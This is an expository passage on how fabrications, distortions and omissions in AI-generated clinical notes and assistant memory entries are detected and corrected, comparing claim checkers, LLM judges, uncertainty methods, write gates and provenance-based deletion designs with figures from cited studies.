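The most accurate methods for detecting fabrications compare the text with its source record. Other methods look for signs of uncertainty in the model that wrote the text, by running the model again or reading its internal signals. If only the stored text remains, a checker can look for contradictions and implausible statements, but a plausible fabrication will usually go undetected.

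### Checking a text claim by claim

A sentence can be partly true and partly false, so many checkers first split the text into single claims. Suppose the note from the invented telephone consultation contains the sentence "Reports fever and takes lisinopril 10 mg daily for high blood pressure." A typical checker works in four steps.

1. It splits the sentence into claims that can each be true or false.
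2. It searches the transcript for passages relevant to each claim.
3. It runs an entailment check, which tests whether those passages support the claim, contradict it or do neither.
4. It combines the results into a verdict on the sentence or the whole note.

| Claim | What the transcript contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The patient reports fever. | She says she has had no fever. | Contradicted |
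| She takes lisinopril. | She says she takes it. | Supported |
| Her dose is 10 mg a day. | She gives this dose. | Supported |
| She takes it for high blood pressure. | Nobody gives a reason. | Neither |

Here the contradicted claim is a distortion and the "neither" claim is a fabrication. But a transcript can also contradict a fabrication. "Chest clear on listening" is fabricated, and the transcript contradicts it because the doctor says he cannot listen to her chest by phone.

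Combining the checks of individual claims into one score can hide a fabrication that those checks found. If a note contains 40 claims and only one is fabricated, the share of supported claims is 97.5%, which looks excellent. A list of the unsupported claims is more useful to a reader than the score.

Splitting can also create errors. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker for summaries of hospital stays. One summary listed several tests and several conditions they had ruled out. From this list, the splitting model produced a claim that an ultrasound of the heart had shown no infection around the eyes, which such a test cannot examine. Such errors may be uncommon. For *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026), five clinicians each rated a different summary for how faithfully and completely a model had split it, and the average was 4.8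 out of 5. However, five summaries are too few to show how often splitting goes wrong.

If the search misses the relevant passage, a true claim will look fabricated. Chung and colleagues found that the number of retrieved facts affected accuracy more than any other setting they varied. Their best versions retrieved 50 facts per claim, and accuracy was still rising at that point. No search is needed when the source is the transcript of a short consultation, because software can give the model the whole transcript.

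### How often a claim checker agrees with clinicians

Chung and colleagues took the records of 100 patients who had been in intensive care at a Boston hospital and had Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model, write a new summary of each stay. They split these summaries and the doctors' original ones into 13,290 statements, each a whole sentence or a single claim. Three clinicians compared each statement with the patient's other notes and labelled it "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed". The majority label became the reference answer, and other clinicians settled the cases where all three differed.

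For the machine-written summaries, the checker matched the reference answer on 92.7% of sentences and 88.8% of single claims. In an updated study that Chung and colleagues later published in *NEJM AI*, the best configuration agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of statements (95% confidence interval 92.3% to 94.0%), according to the scribe audit by Fox and colleagues. That figure may be slightly too high, because the accompanying dataset, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), lists 54 configurations, and the best of many scores is partly due to chance.

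An agreement rate of 93.2% does not show what share of fabrications the checker catches. In an example from the preprint, the checker marked 27 of the 30 claims in a machine-written summary as supported. If those labels are right, a program that approved every claim would score 90% on that summary while missing all three unsupported claims. Two more informative measures are sensitivity, the share of unsupported statements that a checker flags, and specificity, the share of supported statements that it does not flag.

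The preprint also suggests that the checker is better at this work than the average clinician, but it compares the checker's 92.7% on sentences with the 88.5% agreement between clinicians on single claims. On single claims the checker scored 88.8%, almost the same as the clinicians. The comparison also favours the checker because it measures the checker against a majority verdict and each clinician against another individual. Two people who are each right 94% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and who make independent mistakes, agree with each other only 89% of the time.

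Agreement among clinicians was much lower, at 34.0%, for single claims from machine-written summaries that at least one clinician had labelled "not supported". Some of that drop is automatic, because this group excludes every claim that all three clinicians accepted. But if the figure is an average over pairs of clinicians, one dissenter among three produces 33%, so the three were rarely unanimous that a claim lacked support. The reference answers are therefore least reliable for possible fabrications.

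The checker also did worse on the summaries that doctors had written. Even when the researchers merged "not supported" and "not addressed" into one label, agreement on individual claims was 79.2%. The doctors knew things that were not in the available notes, such as what patients had told them at the bedside. A checker would likewise find no support for a correction that a doctor made to a scribe's draft from memory.

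### Whether a reasonable inference counts as supported

Some of the disagreement between clinicians probably comes from claims that can be inferred from the record but aren't stated in it. In the example summary, the model wrote that the patient was intubated (had a breathing tube inserted) because of worsening septic shock. The patient did have septic shock and was intubated, but according to the nursing notes, he needed the tube for a procedure. The model had inferred a wrong cause that many readers would find reasonable.

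Researchers differ on how closely a statement must match its source. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, clinicians could accept a fact only if the record directly supported every meaningful detail. *CARE* (2026), a proposed safety check for medical summaries, accepts paraphrase and compression that keep the clinical meaning. It also labels claims "partial" when their core is sound but their details are imprecise.

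The claim that the patient takes lisinopril for high blood pressure would fail the stricter standard because nobody said why the patient takes the drug. A reviewer who accepts reasonable clinical inferences might pass it because lisinopril is commonly used for high blood pressure, but doctors also prescribe it for heart failure. Vachhani and colleagues flagged far fewer notes once they accepted such inferences, and they argue that one of their two standards is correct. Fox and colleagues think neither is more correct than the other and want auditors to publish the standard with the result.

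The stricter standard suits notes that also serve as evidence, and it can still allow useful inferences, because the note can label them as inferences. For example, "Takes lisinopril, reason not stated, probably high blood pressure" would satisfy both kinds of reviewer.

### Question-based checks and LLM judges

Some older checkers compare answers instead of claims. Software writes questions from the note, such as "Why does the patient take lisinopril?", and answers each one separately from the note and the transcript. If the note gives high blood pressure as the reason and the transcript gives none, the software flags the detail. Writing the questions from the transcript and answering them from the note can reveal omissions. However, the method tests only the details its questions cover, and a model that answers from general knowledge could also answer "high blood pressure" for the transcript,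 which would hide the fabrication.

An LLM judge is simpler to set up. A developer gives a language model the transcript and the note and asks it to find problems. *Artificial Authority*, a review of such judges in healthcare, describes a study by Croxford and colleagues in which a judge took 22 seconds to assess each summary and physicians took about ten minutes. The judge's scores agreed well with the physicians' (an intraclass correlation of 0.818, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the scores rated overall quality, so a judge could agree with the physicians and still miss a particular false statement.

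Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the companion paper to the scribe audit, tested whether judges find particular errors. They could not use existing clinician-written notes as the answer key because each of the 98 they compared with the transcripts contained at least one important discrepancy. The averages were 10.7 in the British notes and 7.1 in the American ones. Missing facts were the largest group, though a good short note may omit some of them on purpose. Other notes turned a doctor's guess into a firm diagnosis.

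Fox and colleagues therefore listed the facts in each transcript and repaired the notes to match. They then made copies with one error each, removing a fact in 293 and adding or altering one in 202. They tried eight versions of a judge, all using the same GPT-family model. The versions differed in whether the instructions mentioned missing information, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score, and whether the software asked the model once or eight times.

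The main measure was how often the judge scored the faulty copy below the correct one, with ties counting half. Guessing would give 0.5. The eight versions scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on missing content.

The first result is encouraging for detecting fabrications and distortions, but it overstates what a judge can do in practice. A hospital has only the draft and no correct copy to compare it with, so the judge has to decide from a single score whether something is wrong. Real errors may also be harder to find than those researchers insert on purpose.

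### Why judges miss omissions

When checking single notes, the best of the eight versions that gave scores flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes, which is hardly better than flagging notes at random. Versions that looked for missing information and gave a yes-or-no verdict flagged more than 40% of notes with an omission, but also about 32% of complete notes.

Fabrications are easier for a judge to detect than omissions because they leave words that can be compared with the transcript. Fox and colleagues cite *AbsenceBench* (Fu and colleagues, 2025), which found that models also have trouble detecting omissions outside medicine, even when they can see the original and edited documents side by side. *AbsenceBench* attributes this to the attention mechanism, which links each word to relevant words elsewhere in the input but cannot link to missing text.

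Changing the judge's instructions improved detection only a little. Composo, which employs Fox and colleagues, uses a judge model whose prompt said that omissions were not errors. Deleting that line did not improve detection. Replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised the share of faulty notes flagged to 25.6%, compared with 13.1% when the line was deleted. All three versions also flagged 12.1% of complete notes.

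Having the software list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one appeared in the note worked better. This replaces the open question of what is missing with a specific check for each fact. Fox and colleagues tested a pipeline that did this in separate steps, and a single prompt that told a reasoning model to do it all at once. An automatic prompt-improving program wrote the single prompt.

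| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best scoring version of the simple judge | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate steps, flagging any missing critical fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt that lists the facts first | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The single prompt cost about 5 cents a note and the pipeline 45 cents, but the pipeline identified the missing fact, so a reviewer would know where to look. Giving the simple judge the list of facts but still asking for one overall score accounted for only about a third of the improvement. Most of the rest came from requiring a separate answer for each fact.

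Averaging those answers lost much of the benefit. A note lists about 38 facts, so omitting one barely changes the average. On a smaller set of notes, both methods wrongly flagged 2.1% of complete notes, but using an average score caught 7.6% of the omissions, while flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6%.

Neither kind of checking can replace the other. Fox and colleagues got a result of only 0.661 when they used the pipeline's coverage score to look for added or altered content, because a note can contain every fact from the consultation and also a fabrication. The pipeline also caught none of the 57 omissions in which the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note, usually under another heading.

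In a test of difficult cases, a physician read ten notes on which the pipeline and the best simple judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which system. The physician agreed with the pipeline every time. However, the physician was one of the paper's authors, the pipeline resembles the process that produced the test, and nobody outside the team has assessed the judges' verdicts.

A person can also write the list of facts. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, clinicians chose the key facts a discharge summary should contain, and several models voted on whether each was there. The models' verdicts agreed with those of a seven-physician panel at a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.67 for a single expert. This is a good way to test a product on a few cases, but choosing the facts for every note would take up much of the time the software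 saves.

### Judges that share the writer's errors

In the VeriFact preprint, the same Llama model wrote the summaries, split them into claims and judged them. A model that misread a passage while writing could misread it again while judging, and so accept a false claim. None of the studies here measures how much this affects detection. Researchers could test it by having several models each judge their own notes and the others', then comparing how many errors each model missed in the two sets.

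Using a different developer's model as the judge should help with mistakes peculiar to one model, but it will not help with weaknesses that models share. When Fox and colleagues repeated two of their tests with a Gemini model, it scored above 0.95 on added or altered content but only 0.551 and 0.683 on omissions, much like the GPT-family judge. Distortions may also be a shared weakness, because every model Zahraei and colleagues tested was less faithful to documents that contradicted what models generally learn in training. For example, a judge from any developer may have learned that doctors examine patients with a cough, and so accept "Chest clear on listening" too readily.

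Suppose two judges each miss 20 of 100 fabrications. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only about four of the same fabrications. If the same cases are hard for both, they could miss the same 20, and the second judge would catch nothing the first had missed.

Panels of model judges do seem to detect fabrications better in practice. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* tested such panels on summaries of cancer research and found that adding models reduced the proportion of hallucinations that passed as supported. Agreement with human experts was highest, at a kappa of 0.67, when four of the five models had to accept a fact. The experts agreed with one another less, with kappas between 0.36 and 0.43, so it is hard to tell how many of the panel's remaining disagreements with them were mistakes.

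Even a good panel cannot catch a speech recognition error, such as a wrong drug name, if all its members work from the same transcript.

### Repeated samples and internal signals

Without a source to compare against, a checker can look for signs that the model was guessing. SelfCheckGPT, an influential 2023 method, has the model produce several more versions of its answer and checks whether they support each statement in the original. It assumes that well-grounded statements will recur across versions, while invented details will vary. Koenecke and colleagues used similar reasoning when they ran recordings through Whisper twice and looked for differences.

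Semantic entropy, another early method, measures the variation. Software groups the sampled answers by meaning, so that "penicillin" and "she can't take penicillin" count as the same answer. If *pᵢ* is the share of answers in group *i*, the entropy is

*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ ln *p*ₙ)

Suppose a patient's answer about allergies is inaudible, and the software prompts a model ten times for the drug she is allergic to. If the output is aspirin four times, penicillin three times and erythromycin three times, the entropy *H* is about 1.09, which suggests guessing. If the output is aspirin all ten times, *H* is zero, as it would be if the patient had clearly said "aspirin".

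Repeated samples can agree on a fabrication because they come from the same weights and the same input. If an "Examination" heading gives a model a 95% chance of writing "Chest clear", all five new drafts will contain the phrase about 77% of the time (0.95^5). Sampling therefore works best on details such as names and dates, where many guesses are equally plausible, and worst on routine phrases that training has made likely. A low temperature setting makes the problem worse because it makes the drafts more alike, whether or not they are true.

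A checker can also use signals from inside the model, which don't require extra drafts. The simplest is the probability the model gave to each word. A low probability may indicate a guess, but it may also mean that several wordings would have worked. Researchers can also train a small classifier on the model's internal activity, using examples that people have labelled as supported or fabricated. Both methods require access to the model's internals, which a hospital that buys a finished scribe may not have.

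In their survey, Alansari and Luqman find no method that works well in every case. Methods based on uncertainty depend heavily on where the developer sets the threshold. Comparing samples can miss subtle factual errors, and trained classifiers need good labelled data. They recommend combining methods, for example by adding a search of outside sources to a trained classifier.

### When only the stored text remains

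Checks based on sampling or internal signals don't require anyone to read the source record, but they depend on the conditions under which the model wrote the text. Suppose an assistant has stored the false entry "User has a dog" and nobody kept the conversation. Software cannot make the extractor process that conversation again, and the word probabilities are lost unless someone saved them. Asking a model whether the user has a dog, with the entry in its input, would produce "yes" every time because each answer would depend on the stored error.

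Other stored text is a poor substitute for the source when checking an entry, because a related entry such as "User walks her dog by the river" may come from the same mistake. Chung and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their checker, which treats everything in a patient's record as true. If a doctor corrects a false diagnosis in a new note, the checker can still retrieve the old note and use it to approve the same mistake in a summary.

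A model can detect text that makes no medical sense even without a source to compare it with. Fox and colleagues tested this on 300 texts from MEDEC, a collection in which physicians had labelled the errors. About half of the texts contained an error. With the threshold set to flag 10% of the correct texts, the model flagged 51.3% of the faulty ones.

Checking whether statements are plausible helps catch errors that conflict with medical knowledge or with the rest of the note, such as a body temperature of 13.7°C. It works least well on fabrications that sound ordinary, such as "Chest clear on listening" or a statement that someone has a dog, because nothing in them suggests that they are false. Readers are also most likely to believe these fabrications.

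### How many flags are correct

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations, including distortions, in 1.47% of the sentences in their test notes, or 147 in every 10,000. At that rate, a detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would correctly flag about 132 of those 147 sentences and wrongly flag about 493 of the other 9,853.

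- It flags 90% of the 147 faulty sentences, which is about 132.
- It wrongly flags 5% of the 9,853 correct sentences, which is about 493.
- It flags about 625 sentences in total, and only 21% of them (132 of 625) are faulty.

In general, if *b* is the share of faulty sentences, the share of flags that are correct is

(sensitivity × *b*) / (sensitivity × *b* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *b*))

In Asgari and colleagues' data, 0.78% of sentences were fabrications in the narrower sense used here. If a reviewer were looking only for these, 12% of the flags would be correct.

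The table keeps sensitivity at 90%, but raising sensitivity would increase the share of correct flags far less than raising specificity. With specificity still at 95%, a detector that caught all 147 faulty sentences would be right in only 23% of its flags.

| Specificity | Sentences flagged | Faulty sentences among them | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 625 | 132 | 21% |
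| 99% | 231 | 132 | 57% |
| 99.9% | 142 | 132 | 93% |

Notes in Asgari and colleagues' study averaged 29 sentences. At that length, a detector with 95% specificity would raise one or two flags per note. If false alarms fell at random, about 77% of accurate notes would contain at least one (1 − 0.95^29). A doctor who finds that four out of five flags are wrong may start dismissing them all without checking, including the correct ones.

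Checking only the flagged sentences would still take far less time than checking everything. Chung and colleagues' clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements three times each, or about 2.4 minutes per label. At that speed, checking 10,000 sentences would take about 406 hours, while checking the 625 flagged ones would take about 25, including 20 spent on false alarms. A consultation transcript is much shorter than a hospital record, so the real times should be lower, but the proportions would be similar. The reviewer would read 6% of the sentences and have a chance to correct 90% of the errors. The detector would miss the other 15 faulty sentences, and a reviewer who relied on it would have no reason to look at them.

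Those detector figures are hypothetical, but results from real notes show the same problem. Fox and colleagues ran their omission pipeline on 261 notes from the scribe audit. It flagged 51.7% of the notes that had a verified omission, but also 22.4% of the notes in which the audit had verified no errors. In the full audit, 15.4% of notes had a verified omission. At these rates, 1,000 notes would produce about 80 correct flags and 190 apparently false ones, so about 30% of the flags would be correct. The true share is probably higher, because the strict audit rejected some omissions that a clinician would want corrected.

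The pipeline had flagged only 2.7% of complete notes in the constructed test, so a buyer cannot rely on a false-alarm rate from a developer's benchmark. Someone has to measure the rate again on notes from the product itself that people have already checked.

A second check on the flagged sentences can remove many of the false alarms. If it kept 95% of the 132 correct flags and rejected 90% of the 493 false ones, about 175 flags would remain, and 72% of them would be correct. This calculation assumes the second check's mistakes are independent of the first's. If both checks use the same model, the second may repeat many of the first's mistakes and so remove fewer false alarms.

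## Storage designs that block or undo false entries

Software can act on a check's result without waiting for a person, for example by refusing to store an entry that fails. This saves time, but nobody catches the checker's mistakes. Developers can also design a memory store so that software can later trace a false entry and remove it along with anything based on it.

### Training a model to write better entries

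TrustMem, a system by Yang and colleagues, uses one language model, the verifier, to help train another, the writer. The writer reads a long text in chunks and adds, revises or deletes memory entries after each one. The verifier receives the new chunk, the edits and the entries they affect, and assesses three things.

- **Coverage:** whether the edits keep the important information from the chunk.
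- **Preservation:** whether valid older entries survive intact.
- **Faithfulness:** whether the chunk or the older entries support everything the writer added or changed.

The verifier combines these into a score from 0 to 1. During training, the writer produces eight sets of edits for each chunk. If the best and worst scores differ by more than 0.15, training makes the best set more probable relative to the worst. This ranking works even if the scores are poorly calibrated, because the verifier only has to score better edits above worse ones. On held-out tasks, the writer averaged 66.3 when trained with ranking and 60.3 when trained to maximize the scores directly.

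Yang and colleagues compare TrustMem with the best rival system for each type of error. The rivals' rates in the table are calculated from the published reductions.

| Error | Best rival | TrustMem | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 13.5% of updates | 8.08% | 40.1% |
| Corruption | 0.67% | 0.14% | 79.1% |
| Hallucination | 0.02% | 0.01% | 50.0% |

The 50% reduction in hallucinations amounts to one update in 10,000, so it probably reflects very few cases. The evaluation also resembles the training. GPT-4o-mini judged the errors under instructions to check for omission, corruption and hallucination, the opposites of the verifier's three criteria. If the verifier and GPT-4o-mini miss the same kind of mistake, training would not discourage it and the evaluation would not count it.

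One of the paper's examples shows how this could happen. An entry presented as a success places an Australian air force base "near Edinburgh, South Australia". The input printed beside it names the base, RAAF Base Edinburgh, and gives its location as 25 km north of Adelaide, but does not mention a place called Edinburgh. The detail may be true, but the writer seems to have inferred it from the base's name.

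HaluMem, the test of memory systems described earlier, provides a more independent comparison. TrustMem found more of the required memories than Mem0 (56.7% against 42.9%), and its entries were more accurate (67.8% against 60.9%). But it hallucinated 0.53% of the required updates, slightly more than Mem0 (0.45%) and Zep (0.42%). Mem0 also attempted far fewer updates. Among updates judged correct or hallucinated, the hallucinated share was 1.1% for TrustMem, 1.7% for Mem0 and 0.9% for Zep.

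The experiments use the verifier to train the writer, not to block bad entries in live use. A trained writer should make fewer mistakes, but any mistake it makes goes into the store unless the developer adds a separate check.

### Blocking entries before storage

A write gate is a check that an entry must pass before the software stores it. Research on such checks, known as memory admission control, often gives more weight to usefulness than to faithfulness. In *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) score each entry on its likely usefulness, how well the conversation supports it, its novelty, its age and its type. The software adds the weighted scores and stores the entry if the total reaches a threshold.

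Removing the support score lowered a combined measure of precision and recall only slightly, from 0.583 to 0.568, whereas removing the type score lowered it to 0.476. The support score measures how many words an entry shares with the conversation in the same order, so "allergic to penicillin" would score well against "not allergic to penicillin". The study reports a precision of 41.7%, but its labels marked which entries were worth keeping, so the rest were not necessarily false.

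Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, describe a gate that tests only whether the available context supports a candidate entry. It prompts a language model five times to rate that support from 0 to 1, and stores the candidate if the average is at least 0.7. To test the gate, they added true facts and altered copies of them to two collections of conversations, for example changing the country someone had moved from. Half of the added facts were false, and without the gate the software would have stored them all. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

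| Collection | True facts stored | False facts stored | False share of stored facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 29 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 34.1% |
| MSC | 38 of 41 | 22 of 41 | 36.7% |

These results come from Qwen2.5-32B. Llama-3.3-70B did better on LoCoMo, storing 34 true facts and eight false ones. On short synthetic texts, the gate stored every true fact, and 1.2% of the facts it stored were false, but Zhang and Li regard this as an upper bound on performance.

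In ordinary use, far fewer than half of the candidates should be false, which makes rejecting true entries a more serious problem. If 100 of 1,000 candidates were false, the gate would block 70 false entries but reject 378 true ones at the LoCoMo rates in the table. At the MSC rates, it would block 46 false entries and reject 66 true ones.

The experiment also made false facts easier to catch, because Zhang and Li had already stored the correct version of each fact and the gate could check for a contradiction. An invention such as "User has a dog" would not contradict any stored fact.

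Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, tested gates on errors that memory systems had made themselves. Of 391 entries written from test conversations, 78 were unsupported or contradicted. One entry, for example, recorded that a user was building a sports academy when she only hoped to establish one. Liu and Zhao tried three language models as gates, each with three ways of checking, and the gates let through 59% to 89% of the 78 bad entries. Showing the models more of the conversation helped them keep true entries, but two of the three then accepted more bad ones.

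More detailed checking can also make models reject supported entries. Liu and Zhao asked the models to confirm four extra details, all true, and left the entries unchanged. Acceptance of supported entries fell from 93.3% to 2.6% with Gemma and from 97.4% to 35.5% with Llama, while Qwen's rate hardly changed. Losing true entries matters because, on questions that depended on a particular memory, leaving it out caused at least as many failures as supplying a distorted version.

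Fixed rules avoid the variation between models. *MemTxn* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule that requires every word of a stored value to appear in the cited passage in the same order. In the researchers' test, the rule accepted all 60 supported values and rejected all 179 altered ones, whereas a language model accepted 72 of the altered ones. However, the researchers had altered the values by adding negations, reordering words or substituting new ones, all of which the rule can detect. As written, the rule would accept "fever" from a passage that says "no fever", because dropping a word does not change the order of the rest. It would also reject an accurate paraphrase.

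A system can check entries again between accepting and using them. In *MemGuard* (2026), these checks stopped most of the wrongly accepted entries, but 22 still became active. The agents later retrieved 18 of these; 12 influenced an action, and six were associated with a failed task.

Repeated evidence can also mislead a gate. In *When Not to Write Memory* (2026), human reviewers rejected all 11 candidate memories that an automatic gate had passed. The candidates came from standard text that a shared tool had put into many records, so the repetition was not independent confirmation.

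### Making stored errors correctable

Gates miss some false entries, so the store also needs ways to find and correct them later. The table lists the main designs and the problem each one addresses.

| Design | How it works | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Raw records | The software keeps the original text beside the summary | Nobody can compare the summary with its source |
| Provenance links | Each entry points to the passage behind it | Finding the source takes too long |
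| Source labels | Entries distinguish a user's statement from a model's inference | A later model treats a guess as a fact |
| Confidence and date fields | The software stores certainty and timing separately from the text | Doubtful or old entries look like any others |
| Expiry | Entries lapse unless something renews them | Nobody notices the error |
| Version history | An update adds a new version and keeps the old one | A bad update destroys a correct entry |
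| Cascading deletion | A correction also reaches entries derived from the error | Copies survive the correction |

In the puzzle experiments described earlier, agents that kept raw records did better than those that rewrote their lessons. But a record can correct an error only if the software consults it. The memory system in *From Lossy to Verified* (2026) checks summaries first. Under its instructions, the model starts a slower, deeper search only if the summaries are ambiguous or lack the answer. The summary "User has a dog" explicitly answers a question about pets, so a model following these instructions would not look further, even if the summary were false.

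**Provenance links.** *Remembering Through Change* (2026) proves that its design can always recover the recorded source of a stored fact if the links are valid and the sources remain in the archive. The proof does not cover whether the source supports the fact. In Liu and Zhao's study, the cited passages were not enough to support 42.5% of the entries from one collection and 51.0% from the other. Searching earlier in the conversation found the missing support for about 60% of these entries. A weak citation is therefore a reason to search further, since deleting every entry that has one would remove many true memories.

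An entry could record where its information came from, such as "The assistant assumed that the user has a dog" instead of "User has a dog." Instructions to keep such details worked well in Zhan and colleagues' experiments. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds a similar distinction into the store. It separates exact quotations, search cues and factual claims, and requires a reference to a supporting quotation for every claim.

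On BEAM-100K, a test of long-term memory, this system scored 48.3 on average, and the next best system scored 40.7. On questions whose answers were missing from the conversation, it scored 37.5, against 25.0 for the best rival. The system also searches its store differently from its rivals, so the labels may not explain the whole gain. The test measured answers and did not count false entries in the store.

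**Confidence and date fields.** When a model rewrites a stored entry, it often misstates when an event happened or whether it was only a plan. Liu and Zhao tracked entries through repeated rewriting and found timing errors in 8.4% of Gemma's entries at first and 69.7% by the fourth round. Errors about whether something was planned, uncertain or real rose from 15.8% to 78.1%. Other conditions also changed between rounds, so rewriting may not have caused all of the increase. Storing the date and status in fields that the rewriting model cannot edit should prevent some of these errors, although the study did not test this.

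**Expiry.** Zhang, Jiang and colleagues' age score halves about every 69 hours. Removing it lowered their combined measure by only 0.013, but the score affects whether the software stores an entry, not when it deletes one, so the result is weak evidence about expiry. The large effect of the type score suggests that an expiry rule should depend on the kind of information. An entry about a cough could lapse after a few weeks, while one about an allergy should stay, although this would also keep an invented allergy.

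**Version history.** *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a system called Kumiho that never edits old versions. A movable tag marks the current version, and ordinary searches skip the rest. MemTxn links each new version to the previous one and uses the later one when two conflict. This works only if later information is more reliable. In one MemTxn example, an earlier entry gives the film director Cédric Klapisch's citizenship as France, and a later one gives it as Malaysia. MemTxn chooses Malaysia, which the test counts as correct, although Klapisch is French.

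MemTxn can also restore the set of entries that was active before a faulty update. In tests with deliberate faults, it recovered the complete earlier set, whereas undoing a single entry could leave a mixture of old and new entries. Something else has to detect the fault first. If nobody notices it for six months, restoring the old set would also undo the correct updates made in that time, which someone would then have to reapply.

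### One correction in two stores

The woman in the invented example now tells her assistant, "I don't have a dog." By then, the store contains the original false entry, "User has a dog," another about walking the dog by the river, and a profile summary that draws on both. In either store, the software first has to match her correction to the original entry. The table shows what could happen next.

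| Existing entry | Store without provenance | Store with provenance |
|---|---|---|
| "User has a dog." | The software deletes it | The software withdraws it and records why |
| "User walks her dog by the river." | It stays unless the search finds it too | The software follows a link to it and withdraws it |
| "Dog owner in York who likes easy walks." | It stays, and may later give rise to a new dog entry | The software withdraws it and writes "Lives in York and likes easy walks." |

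The entry about the river came from a conversation in which the assistant suggested a walk "for you and your dog". A link from each entry to a message would not be enough to trace this one to the original error. The software must also have recorded that "User has a dog" was in the model's input when the model wrote that suggestion.

Counting sources can also preserve a false fact. When someone deletes a conversation, *Stashbird* (2026) removes only the facts that no other conversation supports, and it withholds affected summaries until it has rewritten them. If the river conversation counted as separate support for the dog, the false fact would remain after the first conversation was deleted. To prevent this, the software would have to detect that the second conversation depended on the first.

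### Corrections that reach derived entries

In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of correction on records from AI agents that use tools and complete long tasks. When a source changes, their software immediately withdraws everything derived from it. It then tries to rebuild useful entries from the remaining valid sources and restores only those that pass further checks.

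In tests of six existing memory systems with their normal update methods, between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected entries remained usable after a deletion, a correction or a change to a tool. With MEMOREPAIR, none did. That result follows from the design, because the software withdraws every affected entry and had a complete set of links in the experiment.

Removing even a few links weakened this protection considerably. The last column of the table shows the share of entries that a correction would fail to reach under a simple model. The model assumes that the correction must pass through 19 links to reach each entry and that each link is missing independently with probability *d*, so the share is 1 − (1 − *d*)^19.

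| Links removed | Affected entries still usable | Simple model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% | 9% |
| 1% | 17.7% | 17% |
| 2% | 34.2% | 32% |
| 5% | 61.8% | 62% |

The number 19 was chosen to fit these results, so the match does not prove that the paths were that long. But it shows how a store with 99% of its links could still fail to correct more than a sixth of the affected entries.

Thorough withdrawal also removes useful information, at least temporarily. After corrections, the software restored 45.1% of the entries it classed as repairable in one collection and 33.1% in the other. After deletions, it restored 22.4% and 5.1%. In a medical record, withdrawing a whole summary because one line was wrong could hide a real allergy until the software rebuilt the summary.

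### Costs and the conflict with privacy

Checking takes time. Zhang and Li's gate took 264 to 363 milliseconds per fact, depending on the model. A version using a single yes-or-no question took 23 to 28 milliseconds but did worse on LoCoMo. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues' method took about 2.6 seconds per candidate, almost all of it spent estimating usefulness. A system can run the check after replying to the user, but new information is then unavailable until it finishes.

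Raw text takes up fairly little space. Each user's conversations in HaluMem's shorter dataset come to about 160,000 tokens, or less than a megabyte of plain text. Audio and video take up much more, and they can reveal a person's voice, face or surroundings as well as their words.

Privacy is a harder problem than storage. Checking whether a note matches what was said requires the recording, but a clinic may have to delete recordings to protect its patients. Version history creates a similar conflict. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) reports that one version of Mem0 copied the old text of a deleted memory into a history table. A diagnosis that someone asked the system to forget might therefore remain in that table.

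Provenance can help with deletion as well as correction. In a test described in *Forget the Lineage*, a memory system wrote 967 entries from 2,795 messages, and deleting a message did not delete the entries based on it. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) defines deletion as removing the matching content and every message derived from it, and uses provenance to find the derived messages. *Always-On Agents* (2026), another survey, points out that summarizing can destroy the links needed for such a deletion.

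The software also needs to account for why a source is being deleted. If a user asks an assistant to forget a conversation, the software should normally delete the entries derived from it too, but it has to keep a medical note when a clinic deletes the recording because its retention period has ended.

A clinic could check the note thoroughly, then delete the recording and keep only a short supporting passage for each statement. This would retain less private material, but a short passage can leave out words that change its meaning. In the thumb splint case described earlier, a passage containing only the clinician's first suggestion would seem to support the false note, because it would omit the correction that came right after.

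## Whether a person should review information before it is stored

Fox and colleagues write that the usual reassurance about AI scribes is that a clinician signs every note. Memory entries in AI assistants rarely get even that check. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026) point out in *From authoring to editing* that review protects patients only if clinicians can find the errors in a draft and look for them. They conclude that published research on scribes has not established either condition.

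### What someone who was there can add

A clinician knows things about an appointment that the recording does not contain. If she examined the patient without speaking, only she and the patient can confirm the examination. She also knows which treatment she chose, so the note that recorded an abandoned thumb splint would look wrong to the clinician who had chosen a wrist brace, even though the splint appears in the transcript. Meijer and de Jong caught the advice to continue chemotherapy in one of their own clinic's drafts, and a cardiologist would know that she had not given it.

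O'Kane and colleagues cite evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. That improvement may not carry over to notes written by language models. A misheard word often produces a sentence that makes no sense, as "plant care" did in a cardiology note. A language model's mistakes tend to be fluent and fit the type of document, so reviewers may catch fewer of them.

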